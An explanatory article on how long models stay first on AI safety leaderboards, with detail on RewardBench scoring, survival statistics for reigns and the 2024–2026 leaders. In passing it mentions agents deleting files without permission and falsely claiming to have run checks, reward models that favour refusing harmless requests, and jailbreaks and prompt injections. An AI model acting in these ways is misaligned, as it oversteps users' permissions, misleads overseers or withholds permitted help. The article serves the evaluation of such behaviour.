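# How quickly top rankings on AI safety leaderboards turn over, and why it matters

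## What safety leaderboards rank and what first place means

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, or the companies that develop them, by their score on a stated test. Safety leaderboards use tests related to harm, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests, how easily an attacker can persuade it to comply, or what precautions its developer takes. The entry with the best score holds first place until another entry passes it, the organisers change the test, or the entry disappears from the table.

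The organisers of a safety leaderboard collect test items, for instance several hundred requests for dangerous advice, and run each model on every item. They use a scoring rule to mark each result, usually as right or wrong, then average each model's marks into one number and sort the models by that number. First place therefore depends on the choice of items, scoring rule and weights in the average, as well as on the model.

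Public rankings that bear on safety come in several kinds:

- Accuracy tests for reward models, which are models that score answers during the training of other models. The best known is Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory.
- Tests of a chat model's resistance to misuse. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the research arm of a security company, rank models partly on how well they withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (hostile instructions planted in material that the model reads).
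- Graded company practices. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts read evidence on nine companies, sorted under 37 indicators, and gave each company a letter grade in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit, averaged the grades.
- Votes between two anonymous answers. On the site Arena, a user types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The names appear only after the vote, as Arena's *How It Works* explains.

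Arena, formerly LMArena, uses votes to rank models much as chess federations rate players. Under its old name, the site described its method as an Elo system, in which each result raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's. Users vote for the answer they like better, which may not be the safer one, so Arena's main rankings are mostly useful as a comparison for the safety leaderboards.

A few newer leaderboards fit none of these kinds neatly, because they score how models behave over a long task. Arena's Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions in which they worked as agents using software tools. Arena looked for failures such as deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that the model never ran. For a similar purpose, Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, built 904 staged scenarios with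 conflicting instructions and pressure that mounts over several turns.

### Reward models and preference pairs

Developers use reward models, which the public never talks to, to train language models towards answers that people prefer. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It relies on preference pairs, each consisting of one request, two replies, and a label for which reply is better. Researchers call the better reply "chosen" and the other "rejected".

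Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked flat without anyone noticing. One reply declines and suggests a locksmith in case the flat is the user's own. The other gives working instructions for picking the lock. The refusal is the chosen reply. The reward model scores each reply separately, along with the request, giving say 1.8 for the refusal and −0.7 for the instructions. The pair counts as a win because the chosen reply has the higher score. Accuracy is the share of pairs won, so 85 wins in 100 pairs is 85%. A model that scored at random would get about 50%.

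The gap between two replies' scores can also be converted into a probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for paired comparisons, the chance that people prefer the first reply is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its score minus the second reply's. A gap of 2.5 gives about 92%. The accuracy score doesn't take the size of the gap into account, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 2.5.

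A reward model could do well on pairs like the lock-picking one by scoring every refusal highly. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) guarded against this in the RewardBench paper, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Of the 740 pairs in their safety section, 250 have requests that only sound dangerous, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program would. In those pairs, the chosen reply is the helpful answer and the rejected one is the refusal. Some models do well on only one kind of pair. One model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, scored the chosen reply higher in at least 99% of the pairs in three sets of harmful requests, but in only 35.2% of the pairs with harmless ones. Another, zephyr-7b-gemma, did so in 92.4% of the harmless pairs and 25% of the pairs in the set of dangerous requests.

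Reward models affect safety because their scores are used in the next step of training. The language model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the reward model scores refusals of dangerous requests above compliance, the language model learns to refuse those requests. It also learns to refuse harmless questions if the reward model scores refusals above answers there too.

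The RewardBench paper compares two versions of the chat model Zephyr that differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. The developers trained both with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Researchers can then use the finished chat model itself to score replies. One version got 74.3 on safety and the other 61.0, a gap that Lambert and colleagues attribute to the removal of refusals from the data. This is a single comparison, and it tests how the models score replies rather than what they would write, but it suggests that a modest change in the preference data can greatly change a model's safety score.

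A reward model's rank is less closely linked to the safety of the finished model than this may imply. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) warn in *RewardBench 2*, the successor test, that picking the top-scoring reward model does not guarantee a good model after training. Developers still train with reward models. In November 2026, for example, Arena's researchers described reinforcement learning with a reward model that judges an application by having an agent use it.

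### How much safety is in the score

An average score can hide large differences between sections. RewardBench had four main sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and a fifth, drawn from older test sets, that counted half as much as each of the others. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which led the open models in the paper, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the main sections and 74.3 on the older sets. Its overall score is (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) ÷ 4.5, or 89.0. Safety has a 22% weight in that average.

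Safety makes up one sixth of the RewardBench 2 score, which weights six domains equally. In most domains the reward model must pick the one right reply out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The leader in the 2025 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 and scored 96.7 on safety. An older Skywork model had the highest safety score in the same table, 96.9, but averaged 75.3 and came fifteenth. The 0.2-point safety gap amounts to about one of the 450 safety prompts. The two models were therefore level on safety, even though the overall ranking put them fourteen places and almost nine points apart, largely because the older one did badly at following precise instructions.

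Averages over different goals can also hide trade-offs between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which improving safety reduced accuracy. Two models with the same average may therefore differ, with one safer and the other more accurate.

First place is also relative, so a company can lead a leaderboard while its own practices get worse, provided the others are no better. Anthropic came first in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 points, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. On the US grade-point scale that the index uses, 2.66 is a C+. No company got more than a C− for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for keeping control of very advanced systems. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the same edition said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and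 Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

### What the name in a row refers to

An open-weight model has published parameters, so anyone can download it and repeat a test on the same fixed version years later. A closed model is available only through a service run by the developer or a partner, so outsiders cannot keep a copy and may be unable to repeat the test once the service changes. Lambert and colleagues included closed models on their public leaderboard but left them out of their paper's main table because nobody else could reproduce the scores. The difference matters for rankings because both kinds of model compete near the top. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

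Even a closed model's full product name may not identify the exact system tested. A model version is one exact release, and many releases also have effort settings, which control how much computation the model uses for reasoning before it answers. In Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, GPT-6 Luna has three rows: +2.86% at maximum effort, −1.04% at medium and −4.80% at low. New versions can also appear quickly under the same name. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash joined the agent leaderboard on 14 September 2026, and a version with the date 17 October in its name joined it on 19 October.

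Leaderboard organisers label model settings inconsistently. In late November 2026 the F5 Labs top ten listed "Claude Fable 5.1 Max Effort" and "Claude Opus 5", without specifying the second model's setting. "Claude is first" refers to a family of many models, some of which may rank much lower in the same table.

### "State of the art"

In research papers, "state of the art" means the best result so far on some test. Lambert and colleagues used the phrase in this sense to describe ArmoRM, which scored 89.0. The description is accurate when written but can quickly go out of date. Starling-RM-34B ranked first when RewardBench opened in March 2024, but was already fifth among the open models in that paper's table.

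European regulators use "state of the art" in a different sense from researchers. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI, and a code of practice turns those duties into concrete measures. For the models that carry the greatest risks, several central provisions of the code require signatories to meet the state of the art in managing risk. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the Act nor the code specifies how to decide which measures qualify, or who settles rival claims. They propose three criteria: a measure should be technically feasible, its benefit should be in proportion to its burden, and outsiders should be able to check it. A high rank doesn't directly show that a developer meets any of these criteria, because it measures how a model did on a test, while the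 code covers how a company manages risk. If a developer advertises "state-of-the-art safety" because its model ranked first, it is using the term as researchers do, but a regulator may well understand it in the legal sense.

### Who relies on first place

Developers consult leaderboards when they choose what to train with, and Ai2 hoped from the start that RewardBench would inform such decisions. Developers also use leaderboards for feedback, and Arena tests models for laboratories before release. Researchers cite a rank as evidence that a method works. In October 2026, for example, Arena's team reported that a new training recipe had lifted an image model to second place on Arena's live leaderboard.

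Buyers learn about the rankings secondhand. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), from the trade publication eWeek, treats the grades as a question about vendors and warns that they do not certify how safely any one model performs in use. Banks also pass on rankings. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) covers Arena's general ranking, not a safety one, and notes that the order has changed dozens of times in three years and that the margin between first and tenth is often too small to be statistically significant. For regulators, the phrase "state of the art" matters because someone will have to decide which evidence supports it.

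A leaderboard's top name can change without any developer having built a better model, though these readers tend to take the change as news about the models. The gap between the old and new leaders may be no wider than chance would produce. The organisers may have replaced some test items, altered the scoring rule or removed the old leader from the list. The new leader's developer may have prepared the entry with the test in mind, or tried several versions in private and submitted the best. A buyer who switches to the new leader gets a safer product only if the model is better, and the ranking alone seldom shows whether it is.

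## How to measure how long a first place lasts

A ranking is more useful to a buyer who also knows how long its leaders usually stay in first place. The basic unit for measuring this is the reign, the unbroken time one entry spends in first place on one leaderboard. A model that leads for five weeks, loses first place and later regains it for three weeks has had two reigns.

Two people using the same leaderboard can get quite different lengths for the same first place, depending on which dates they use, what they count as an entry, how often they check the leaderboard and how they handle ties.

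### Four choices behind every reign

A model has a release date and, on each leaderboard, a listing date, when its score first appears. Epoch AI, a research organisation that found a median reign of about seven weeks on its index of general capability, counts from one leader's release to the next's, working out afterwards which model would have been first on each day. Listing dates show what readers could see at the time, but they depend on the organisers' schedule. For example, Arena added Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) to its web development leaderboard on 23 October 2026 and to its agent leaderboard a day later. Listing delays change the measured length of a reign when they differ between models. If the old leader was listed one week after its release and the new leader five weeks after, the old leader's reign is four weeks longer by listing date than by release date.

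Counting by developer instead of by model can turn several short reigns into one long one. In Epoch's data, four OpenAI models held first place in succession from 11 December 2025: GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. The first three reigns lasted 56, 28 and 49 days, and the fourth was still running when the data ended in June 2026. Counted by developer, OpenAI had a single reign of more than six months. A buyer choosing a supplier may care more about the developer's reign, while a researcher who wants to repeat a test needs the model's.

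Monthly copies of a leaderboard tend to show fewer and longer reigns than daily copies. Suppose model A leads on 1 March, B overtakes it on 8 March, and C overtakes B on 20 March. Copies saved on the first of each month show A and then C, so they miss B's 12-day reign and make A's look longer than it was.

The last choice is how to treat ties. In the week of 9–15 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1526 on Arena's overall leaderboard and Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, scored 1522. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, treated the two as joint first because the gap was within the margin of error. If only the highest score counts, Carbon alone was first. If ties count, a model keeps first place until a rival leads it by more than the margin of error.

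Epoch uses the strict rule, and says that several reigns would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. A tiny gap can also keep a reign going. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 on Epoch's index, and Claude Fable 5, released 47 days later, scored 161.00. If Fable 5 had scored 0.3 points more, GPT-5.5 Pro's reign would have ended then.

### Reigns that have not ended

When someone measures the reigns on a leaderboard, the last one is usually still running, so only its minimum length is known. Statisticians call such a reign censored. *Extremes and Records* (2019), a text on the mathematics of record-breaking, gives an example in which the first three records last 3, 2 and 4 steps and the fourth lasts at least 4.

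Reigns can also be censored because the organisers stop taking entries or remove the leader from the list, or because the reign began before the record did. A change of test is harder to classify. When a new test puts another name at the top, the reign has ended if the question is how long a name stays there, but it is censored on that day if the question is how long a better model takes to arrive, because nobody will find out when a rival would have won on the old test.

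Leaving censored reigns out of the average makes it too low, because long reigns are more likely than short ones to be still running. Treating censored reigns as if they had just ended also makes the average too low.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to study patients' survival, avoids both mistakes. For each time at which at least one reign ended, it takes the reigns still running just before and finds the share that continued. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated share of reigns that last beyond a given time:

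S(t) = S(previous) × (1 − d/n)

Here n is the number of reigns still running just before time t, d is the number that ended at t, and S starts at 1. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a medical statistics tutorial, explains that each patient contributes information for as long as researchers know that the event has not happened. Similarly, a censored reign counts towards n until its record stops, then leaves the calculation without counting towards d.

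Take eight invented reigns from several leaderboards, lasting 2, 4, 5+, 7, 9, 9+, 14 and 20+ weeks. The plus signs mark censored reigns.

| Week | Reigns running just before | Reigns that ended | Share that continued | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 60% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 45% |
| 14 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 22.5% |

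The number of reigns still running falls from seven to five between weeks 4 and 7 because one reign ended in week 4 and the record of another stopped in week 5. *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* gives the same rule for patients, subtracting both events and censored cases from the count before the next step.

The estimated median is nine weeks, the earliest point by which at least half of the reigns have ended. Leaving out the three censored reigns would lower it to seven. The difference is larger for long reigns. Only one of the five finished reigns (20%) lasted more than nine weeks, while the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which includes the censored reigns, is 45%.

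With so few reigns, the end of the table is unreliable. The drop from 45% to 22.5% occurs because one reign ended when only two were still being tracked. The method also assumes that censoring is unrelated to how long a reign would have lasted. That is reasonable when the record stops at today's date, but doubtful when organisers close a leaderboard because its leader has a nearly perfect score. That leader might have stayed first for a long time, in which case the estimate would be too short.

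### Turnover in the rest of the table

A leaderboard with only five or six past leaders gives little to average, so it helps to look at changes further down as well. Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of ranking*, define turnover as the number of distinct entries seen so far divided by the length of the list:

o(t) = N(t)/N(0)

N(0) is the length of the list, such as 10 for a top ten, and N(t) is the number of different entries that have appeared in it up to time t. Turnover is N(t)/N(0), so it starts at 1. Its average growth per step is the final value minus 1, divided by the number of steps. This average is 0 if no new entry ever appears and 1 if every update replaces the whole list with entries never seen before.

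Suppose 32 different models appear in a top ten over 12 monthly copies. Turnover is then 32/10, or 3.2, and it grows by an average of (3.2 − 1)/11, or 0.2, a month, so an average of two new models enter the top ten each month.

In *Ranking dynamics of urban mobility*, Wang (2025) applied the formula to hourly rankings of the 100 busiest places in Chinese cities. In Beijing, 347 places appeared in the top 100 during a day, and only eight stayed there all day. Average growth was 0.107 an hour in Beijing and 0.01 in Taizhou.

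This measure doesn't count an entry as new if it drops out and later returns. Another measure from Iñiguez and colleagues, called rank change, is closer to how long an entry stays in first place. It is the chance that a given position has a different occupant from one copy of the list to the next. If the leader differs in one of every ten weekly comparisons, each leader stays in first place for about ten weeks on average.

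Iñiguez and colleagues studied 30 rankings, including those of universities, companies, chess players and English words. In most of them, the top positions were stable even when many entries came and went lower down. The speed of change varied widely. In their data, 140 universities appeared in a top 100 over 14 yearly lists, so the number of first-time entrants each year averaged about 3% of the list's length. For popular software projects on GitHub, the same calculation gives about 13% a day.

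These rates need a unit of time, because turnover from one copy to the next rises when the copies are further apart. Iñiguez and colleagues tested this by keeping only every second copy, every third and so on. Turnover between copies rose, but the estimated rate at which new entries replaced old ones stayed roughly constant per unit of time. Rates from a weekly leaderboard and a monthly one are therefore comparable only when they use the same unit.

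The researchers reproduced the main patterns with a model of only two random processes. In one, an entry jumps to a random position and pushes others up or down. In the other, a new entry replaces an old one. *Universality out of order*, a commentary on the work, points out that the model doesn't assume any underlying quantity that determines the ranking. Realistic turnover can therefore arise without any difference in quality, so turnover alone is poor evidence that new entries are better.

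A university's score in these rankings changes every year, but on many AI leaderboards the model and the test are both fixed, so a model normally keeps the score it got on entry. The top model loses first place only when a new model beats every earlier score. Statisticians call such a result a record, and they have a well-developed theory of how often records occur by chance.

### How often chance alone produces a new leader

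Suppose that models never improve and that each new score is an independent draw from the same distribution. The chance that the nth score is a record is then 1/n because, as Krug explains in *Records in a changing world*, each of the n scores is equally likely to be the highest. This holds for any distribution, provided that exact ties do not occur.

The tenth entry therefore has a 10% chance of taking first place, and the hundredth has a 1% chance. The expected number of leaders is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which is about 2.9 after 10 entries, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. For a large number of entries n, the sum is close to ln n + 0.58.

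First places last longer as entries accumulate. The leader after m entries is still first after n entries with probability m/n. The leader after 50 entries therefore has an even chance of staying first through the next 50, and the leader after 500 has the same chance of staying first through the next 500.

Epoch's index has had 18 leaders among models released since January 2023, starting with GPT-4, which is far above this baseline. Chance alone would produce about 5.7 leaders among the 168 models it covers from that period, with a standard deviation of about 2. Epoch doesn't score every model, but even 1,000 models would produce only about 7.5 leaders by chance.

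Growth in the number of competitors can make new records more frequent each year, but it cannot explain 18 leaders among 168 models. Krug describes a model in which the number of entrants grows by a constant factor a in each period. The chance of a new record per period then settles at (a − 1)/a. If the field doubles every year, that chance is 50% a year, even if the average entrant does not improve. This growth only makes entries arrive faster, and the nth entry still has a 1/n chance of setting a record.

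If the average score rises by c with each entry, the chance that a new entry takes first place eventually settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero. If the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a common bell-like distribution, that chance is 1 − e^(−c/b), where b measures the spread of the scores. When c is one tenth of b, each new entry has about a 9.5% chance of taking first place. When c equals b, the chance is 63%. Turnover can therefore stay steady even when progress is slow, as long as the scores are close together.

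Krug also studied scores whose spread widens over time, as if each new draw were multiplied by a steadily growing factor. This produces more records than the basic model, but in the cases of gradual widening that Krug worked out, records still become rarer over time.

Frequently replacing the test can keep turnover high even when models aren't improving. If all models are equally good, the next entrant has a 1 in 101 chance of taking first place on a test with 100 entries, but a 1 in 11 chance on a new test with ten.

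### How long a claim stays true

Suppose researchers correctly describe a model as first on the day it takes the lead, and their paper comes out 26 weeks later. We can roughly estimate how likely the model is to still be first by looking at how long earlier models stayed first.

The simplest assumption is that a leader has the same chance of losing first place every week, however long it has been there. With a median reign of seven weeks, that chance is 9.4%. Half of new leaders are still first after seven weeks, a quarter after 14 and an eighth after 21. After 26 weeks, the share still first is 2^(−26/7), or about 8%.

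The share of leaders that keep first place for 26 weeks is sensitive to the median time in first place. If the median were four weeks, only 1% would last that long. If counting by developer or allowing for ties raised it to 14 weeks, 28% would.

The constant rate doesn't fit Epoch's own data well. From 29 February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus took the lead, to 23 April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro did, there were 16 finished reigns. They averaged seven weeks (49 days), about the same as the median. Under a constant rate, a few long reigns would have pulled the average up to about ten weeks, and about four of the 16 would have lasted more than 14 weeks. None lasted that long, which would have about a 1% chance of happening if the rate were constant.

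Time in first place varied less than a constant rate of turnover predicts, perhaps because developers release new models every few months. If so, a model that has led for ten weeks may be more likely to be overtaken soon than one that took the lead last week. The 8% estimate of survival to 26 weeks is probably too high for this period.

But GPT-4, the leader just before this period, stayed in first place for 352 days. If the replacement rate were constant and the median reign were seven weeks, fewer than 1% of reigns would last that long. The rate evidently changed, and it could change again. On a leaderboard where models have stopped improving, the leader's risk of being replaced should fall over time, as it does in the chance baseline. A single rate also ignores the size of the lead. A model ten points ahead is likely to last longer than one 0.3 points ahead.

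### Why today's leader tends to have a long reign

The 8% figure applies to a new leader. Someone who checks a leaderboard on a random day will usually find a leader partway through its time in first place, and that time will tend to be longer than average, an effect statisticians call length-biased sampling.

If a leaderboard has had two reigns in first place, one of 2 weeks and one of 18, their average length is 10 weeks. A visitor on a random day has a 10% chance of arriving during the short reign and a 90% chance of arriving during the long one, so the reign a visitor sees lasts 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 18, or 16.4 weeks, on average.

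*Estimating duration in sex work from cross-sectional studies* gives the general formula for the same problem in surveys. The first places under way at randomly chosen moments have an average full length equal to the true average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation divided by the true average. If leaders are replaced at a constant rate, CV is 1, so the measured average is twice the true one. In Epoch's data, GPT-4 was one of 18 leaders but held first place on nearly 30% of the days.

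The bias can affect a researcher compiling a leaderboard's history as well as a casual visitor, because long reigns are more likely to appear in a few archived copies. The reign already under way when a record starts is also more likely to be a long one. *Pseudo‐Observation Approach for Length‐Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* describes the medical equivalent, in which patients enter a study only if they have survived until recruitment. For a leaderboard, one remedy is to leave out the reign that was already running. If its start date is known, the researcher can instead include it in the Kaplan-Meier calculation only from the age it had reached when the record began.

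A leader that has held first place for a long time won't necessarily hold it for much longer. If leaders are replaced at a constant rate and the median reign is seven weeks, the reign in progress on a random day lasts about 20 weeks on average, but about ten of those weeks have already passed. The leader's chance of staying first for another 26 weeks is 8%, however long it has already led. If every reign lasted exactly seven weeks, the leader on a random day would have three and a half weeks left on average.

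## Who has led the reward model rankings since 2024

At least five models held first place on the original RewardBench between its launch in March 2024 and the end of that year. RewardBench 2 succeeded it in June 2025, and a model from the Chinese company Skywork AI took the lead there in July. That model seems to have kept its lead, as it still had the best score of any trained reward model in a comparison from June 2026.

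### Five leaders in nine months

Ai2 launched RewardBench on 20 March 2024 with results for more than 30 models. Starling-RM-34B, from a team at Berkeley, came first. The launch post ranked the top five but gave no scores. Three of those five were chat models trained with direct preference optimization rather than purpose-built reward models, so Starling had little specialised competition.

ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, from the research group RLHFlow, took first place within about three months. It has 8 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many as Starling. It rates each reply on 19 qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and a small extra network sets how much each quality counts for each request. NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron-4-340B-Reward followed in June 2024.

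By October 2024, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B led the rankings with 93.8 points. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) attributes the result to careful data selection. The developers trained the model on about 80,000 preference pairs. When they trained the same base model on a public collection of 700,000 pairs, it scored 88.1.

INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, from INF Tech, took first place by the end of the year. Its developers reused Skywork's data and had GPT-4o rate how much better the chosen reply was in each pair, so that clear-cut pairs counted for more in training. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), which tested 27 models for social bias, reports that ArmoRM and INF-ORM both ranked first when they came out. A later Skywork paper, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), lists INF-ORM's score as 95.1.

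| Leader | Score | In first place | Evidence for first place | End of reign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | Not in the launch post | From 20 March 2024 | First-hand (Ai2) | By June 2024 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | Between March and June 2024 | Second-hand (Ghazaryan and Dönmez) | About June 2024 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | From about June 2024 | Second-hand (Liu and colleagues, 2024) | By October 2024 |
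| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | By October 2024 | First-hand (Liu and colleagues, 2024) | By December 2024 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | By December 2024 | Second-hand (Ghazaryan and Dönmez) | Censored: Ai2 froze the leaderboard |

Ghazaryan and Dönmez alone would be weak support for the ArmoRM and INF-ORM rows, because they misstate the rank of another model, but other evidence agrees with them on both. ArmoRM led the open models in the original RewardBench paper. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists some of the ranks from September 2025, with QRM-Gemma-2-27B third and a retrained version of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model fourth, at 94.3 points. INF-ORM and LDL-Reward (95.0) both scored more than 94.3, so they must have filled the top two places.

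The same ranks show how far former leaders fall. ArmoRM was 24th by then, and the original Skywork model was sixth.

### How long the first leaders lasted

The table probably leaves out some short reigns, because published tables rarely say when each model entered. Five more models scored high enough to have led for a while in 2024:

- SFR-LLaMa-3.1-70B-Judge, with a score of 92.7 that Ai2 had not verified, if it entered before Skywork's first model.
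- Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (93.9), if it entered between Skywork's original model (93.8) and the retrained one (94.3).
- The retrained Skywork model itself, if nothing better had arrived by then.
- QRM-Gemma-2-27B and LDL-Reward, if they entered before INF-ORM.

INF-ORM took the lead no later than 31 December 2024, 41 weeks after the launch. If only the four earlier models in the table led before it, they spent an average of about ten weeks each in the lead. If all five of the other candidates also led, the average was between four and five weeks.

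These averages are too low because they leave out INF-ORM's unfinished reign. If Ai2 kept taking entries until RewardBench 2 opened, about 63 weeks after the launch, and leaders were replaced at a constant rate, the usual estimate of the average reign is 63 weeks divided by the number of reigns that ended. That gives about 16 weeks with four finished reigns and seven weeks with nine, so a typical leader on the first RewardBench lasted somewhere between one and four months. Epoch AI's median of seven weeks for general capability falls within that range, but there is too little RewardBench data to tell whether reward models turned over faster or slower.

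Small differences in how people calculate the score could also matter when the top scores are close. ArmoRM has 89.0 points when the average includes the older test sets, and 90.8 when it covers only the four main sections, as most later tables do. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives it 90.4 instead of 90.8, only because it lists a safety score of 90.5 rather than 92.2. It also lists a lower safety score for Nemotron-4-340B, which lowers that model's average from 92.2 to 92.0. Neither change affects the order of the leaders in the table, but ArmoRM's 0.4-point difference is larger than the gap between INF-ORM and LDL-Reward.

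### The same data behind different names

The names at the top changed more than the underlying models did. INF-ORM was trained on a version of Skywork's data, and several other high-ranking entries were Skywork models that other researchers had trained further. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that 16 of the top 20 models on the first RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. They concluded that open reward models had made little progress since September 2024. Skywork had an interest in that conclusion because the paper introduced its next generation of models, but results on the new test partly support it.

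Former leaders kept their order on RewardBench 2, which their developers could not have prepared for. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 45.5 for Starling, 66.5 for ArmoRM, 75.8 for Skywork's original 27B model and 76.5 for INF-ORM. The first two changes of leader in that list were therefore large improvements, of 21 and 9 points. The last was an improvement of 0.7 points, even though INF-ORM had led by 1.3 on the first RewardBench, where there was much less room to improve. Skywork's retrained model scored half a point higher than its original on the first RewardBench but half a point lower on RewardBench 2.

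Ai2 has frozen the first RewardBench, so INF-ORM will stay first indefinitely. The results are still online, with a warning that many of the top models had contaminated training data. Skywork's 2025 model scores 96.4 on the old test and would have replaced INF-ORM, so INF-ORM's time in first place counts as censored rather than very long.

Researchers still use the frozen test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 93.6 for its new 8-billion-parameter model, next to scores from Skywork's 2024 report. A score of 93.6 would not have ranked first even in October 2024.

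### How RewardBench 2 differs

Ai2 built RewardBench 2 to be harder and less predictable for developers. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished requests that people typed to chatbots. The team checked them against twenty widely used tests to make sure none overlapped. In most sections, each prompt comes with one right reply and three wrong ones. On average, models score about 20 points lower than on the first version.

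The 1,865 items fall into six sections:

- **Factuality** (475 items). Some of the wrong replies come from models that the researchers told to slip in subtle errors. Two language models had to agree on whether each reply was accurate.
- **Precise instruction following** (160). One reply obeys an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", and three break it. A program checks which is which.
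- **Maths** (183). The questions run from school physics to university calculus. The researchers checked every item by hand.
- **Safety** (450). One reply rightly declines the request and three comply.
- **Focus** (495). Three of the replies answer a slightly altered version of the request, so they miss the point.
- **Ties** (102). These questions have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

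The ties section has its own scoring rule. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and the rest on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Suppose red and green are right answers and brown is wrong. A reward model that gives red 3.0, green 2.6 and brown 1.0 does well, because both right answers beat brown by at least 1.6 and are only 0.4 apart. If it gave red 5.0, green 2.0 and brown 1.0, it would still have the order right, but it would do worse because red and green would be 3.0 apart while green would beat brown by only 1.0.

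In RewardBench 2's safety section, the correct reply is always a refusal, so a reward model that always scored refusals highest would do well. The first RewardBench guarded against this by including harmless requests. A high safety score on RewardBench 2 is therefore good evidence that a model rewards refusals when they are warranted, but little evidence of whether it would also reward refusals of harmless questions.

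The six sections have equal weight, so each item in a smaller section has more effect on the overall score. One instruction-following item is worth about 0.10 points, three times as much as one focus item.

### From Gemini to Skywork

The April 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest in Malik and colleagues' original results, with 77.2. QRM-Gemma-2-27B followed with 76.7, and INF-ORM and Claude Opus 4 tied on 76.5. The half-point gap between first and second was equivalent to about five instruction-following items. Gemini's strengths were maths and instruction following, but it came eleventh of the 25 listed models on safety, behind QRM-Gemma, INF-ORM and all four older Skywork models.

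Gemini may have lost its place without any model outscoring it. The file history of Ai2's *reward-bench*, the software behind the public table, includes a change that hid preview models, which would have removed Gemini. If no better model had joined by then, this change alone made QRM-Gemma the leader.

The next leader was probably LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, which scored 82.1. It checks replies against short tests written in plain language. In July 2025 Skywork released Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 84.1 with about a ninth as many parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it on 26 million preference pairs. Human annotators checked a small share of the data, and language models labelled much of the rest, using those examples as a guide.

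| Section | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 87.2 | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 54.4 | 66.2 |
| Maths | 72.7 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 91.3 | 96.7 |
| Focus | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 90.1 | 81.2 |
| Overall | 82.1 | 84.1 |

Skywork's lead over LMUnit depends heavily on the instruction-following section, without which the two models would score 87.7 and 87.6. If every item had equal weight, Skywork would still lead by two points, because safety would count for more. The choice of sections therefore affects this change of leader more than the weights do. On safety alone, Skywork is clearly ahead of LMUnit, but Skywork's 2024 model had already scored 96.9.

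Skywork also published an experimental "40M" version, trained on the same 26 million pairs plus others it had first discarded. In the added pairs, the researchers swapped the labels, so the reply originally marked as worse became the chosen one. The 40M version scored 86.5, but Ai2's table lists the ordinary version first, with 84.1.

### Why the 2025 leader has lasted

The model that scored 84.1 ranks first in Ai2's newest published results. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) also lists it as the best of the trained reward models it compares. If the model still led in early December 2026, it had led for about 17 months, or ten times Epoch's median lead for general capability.

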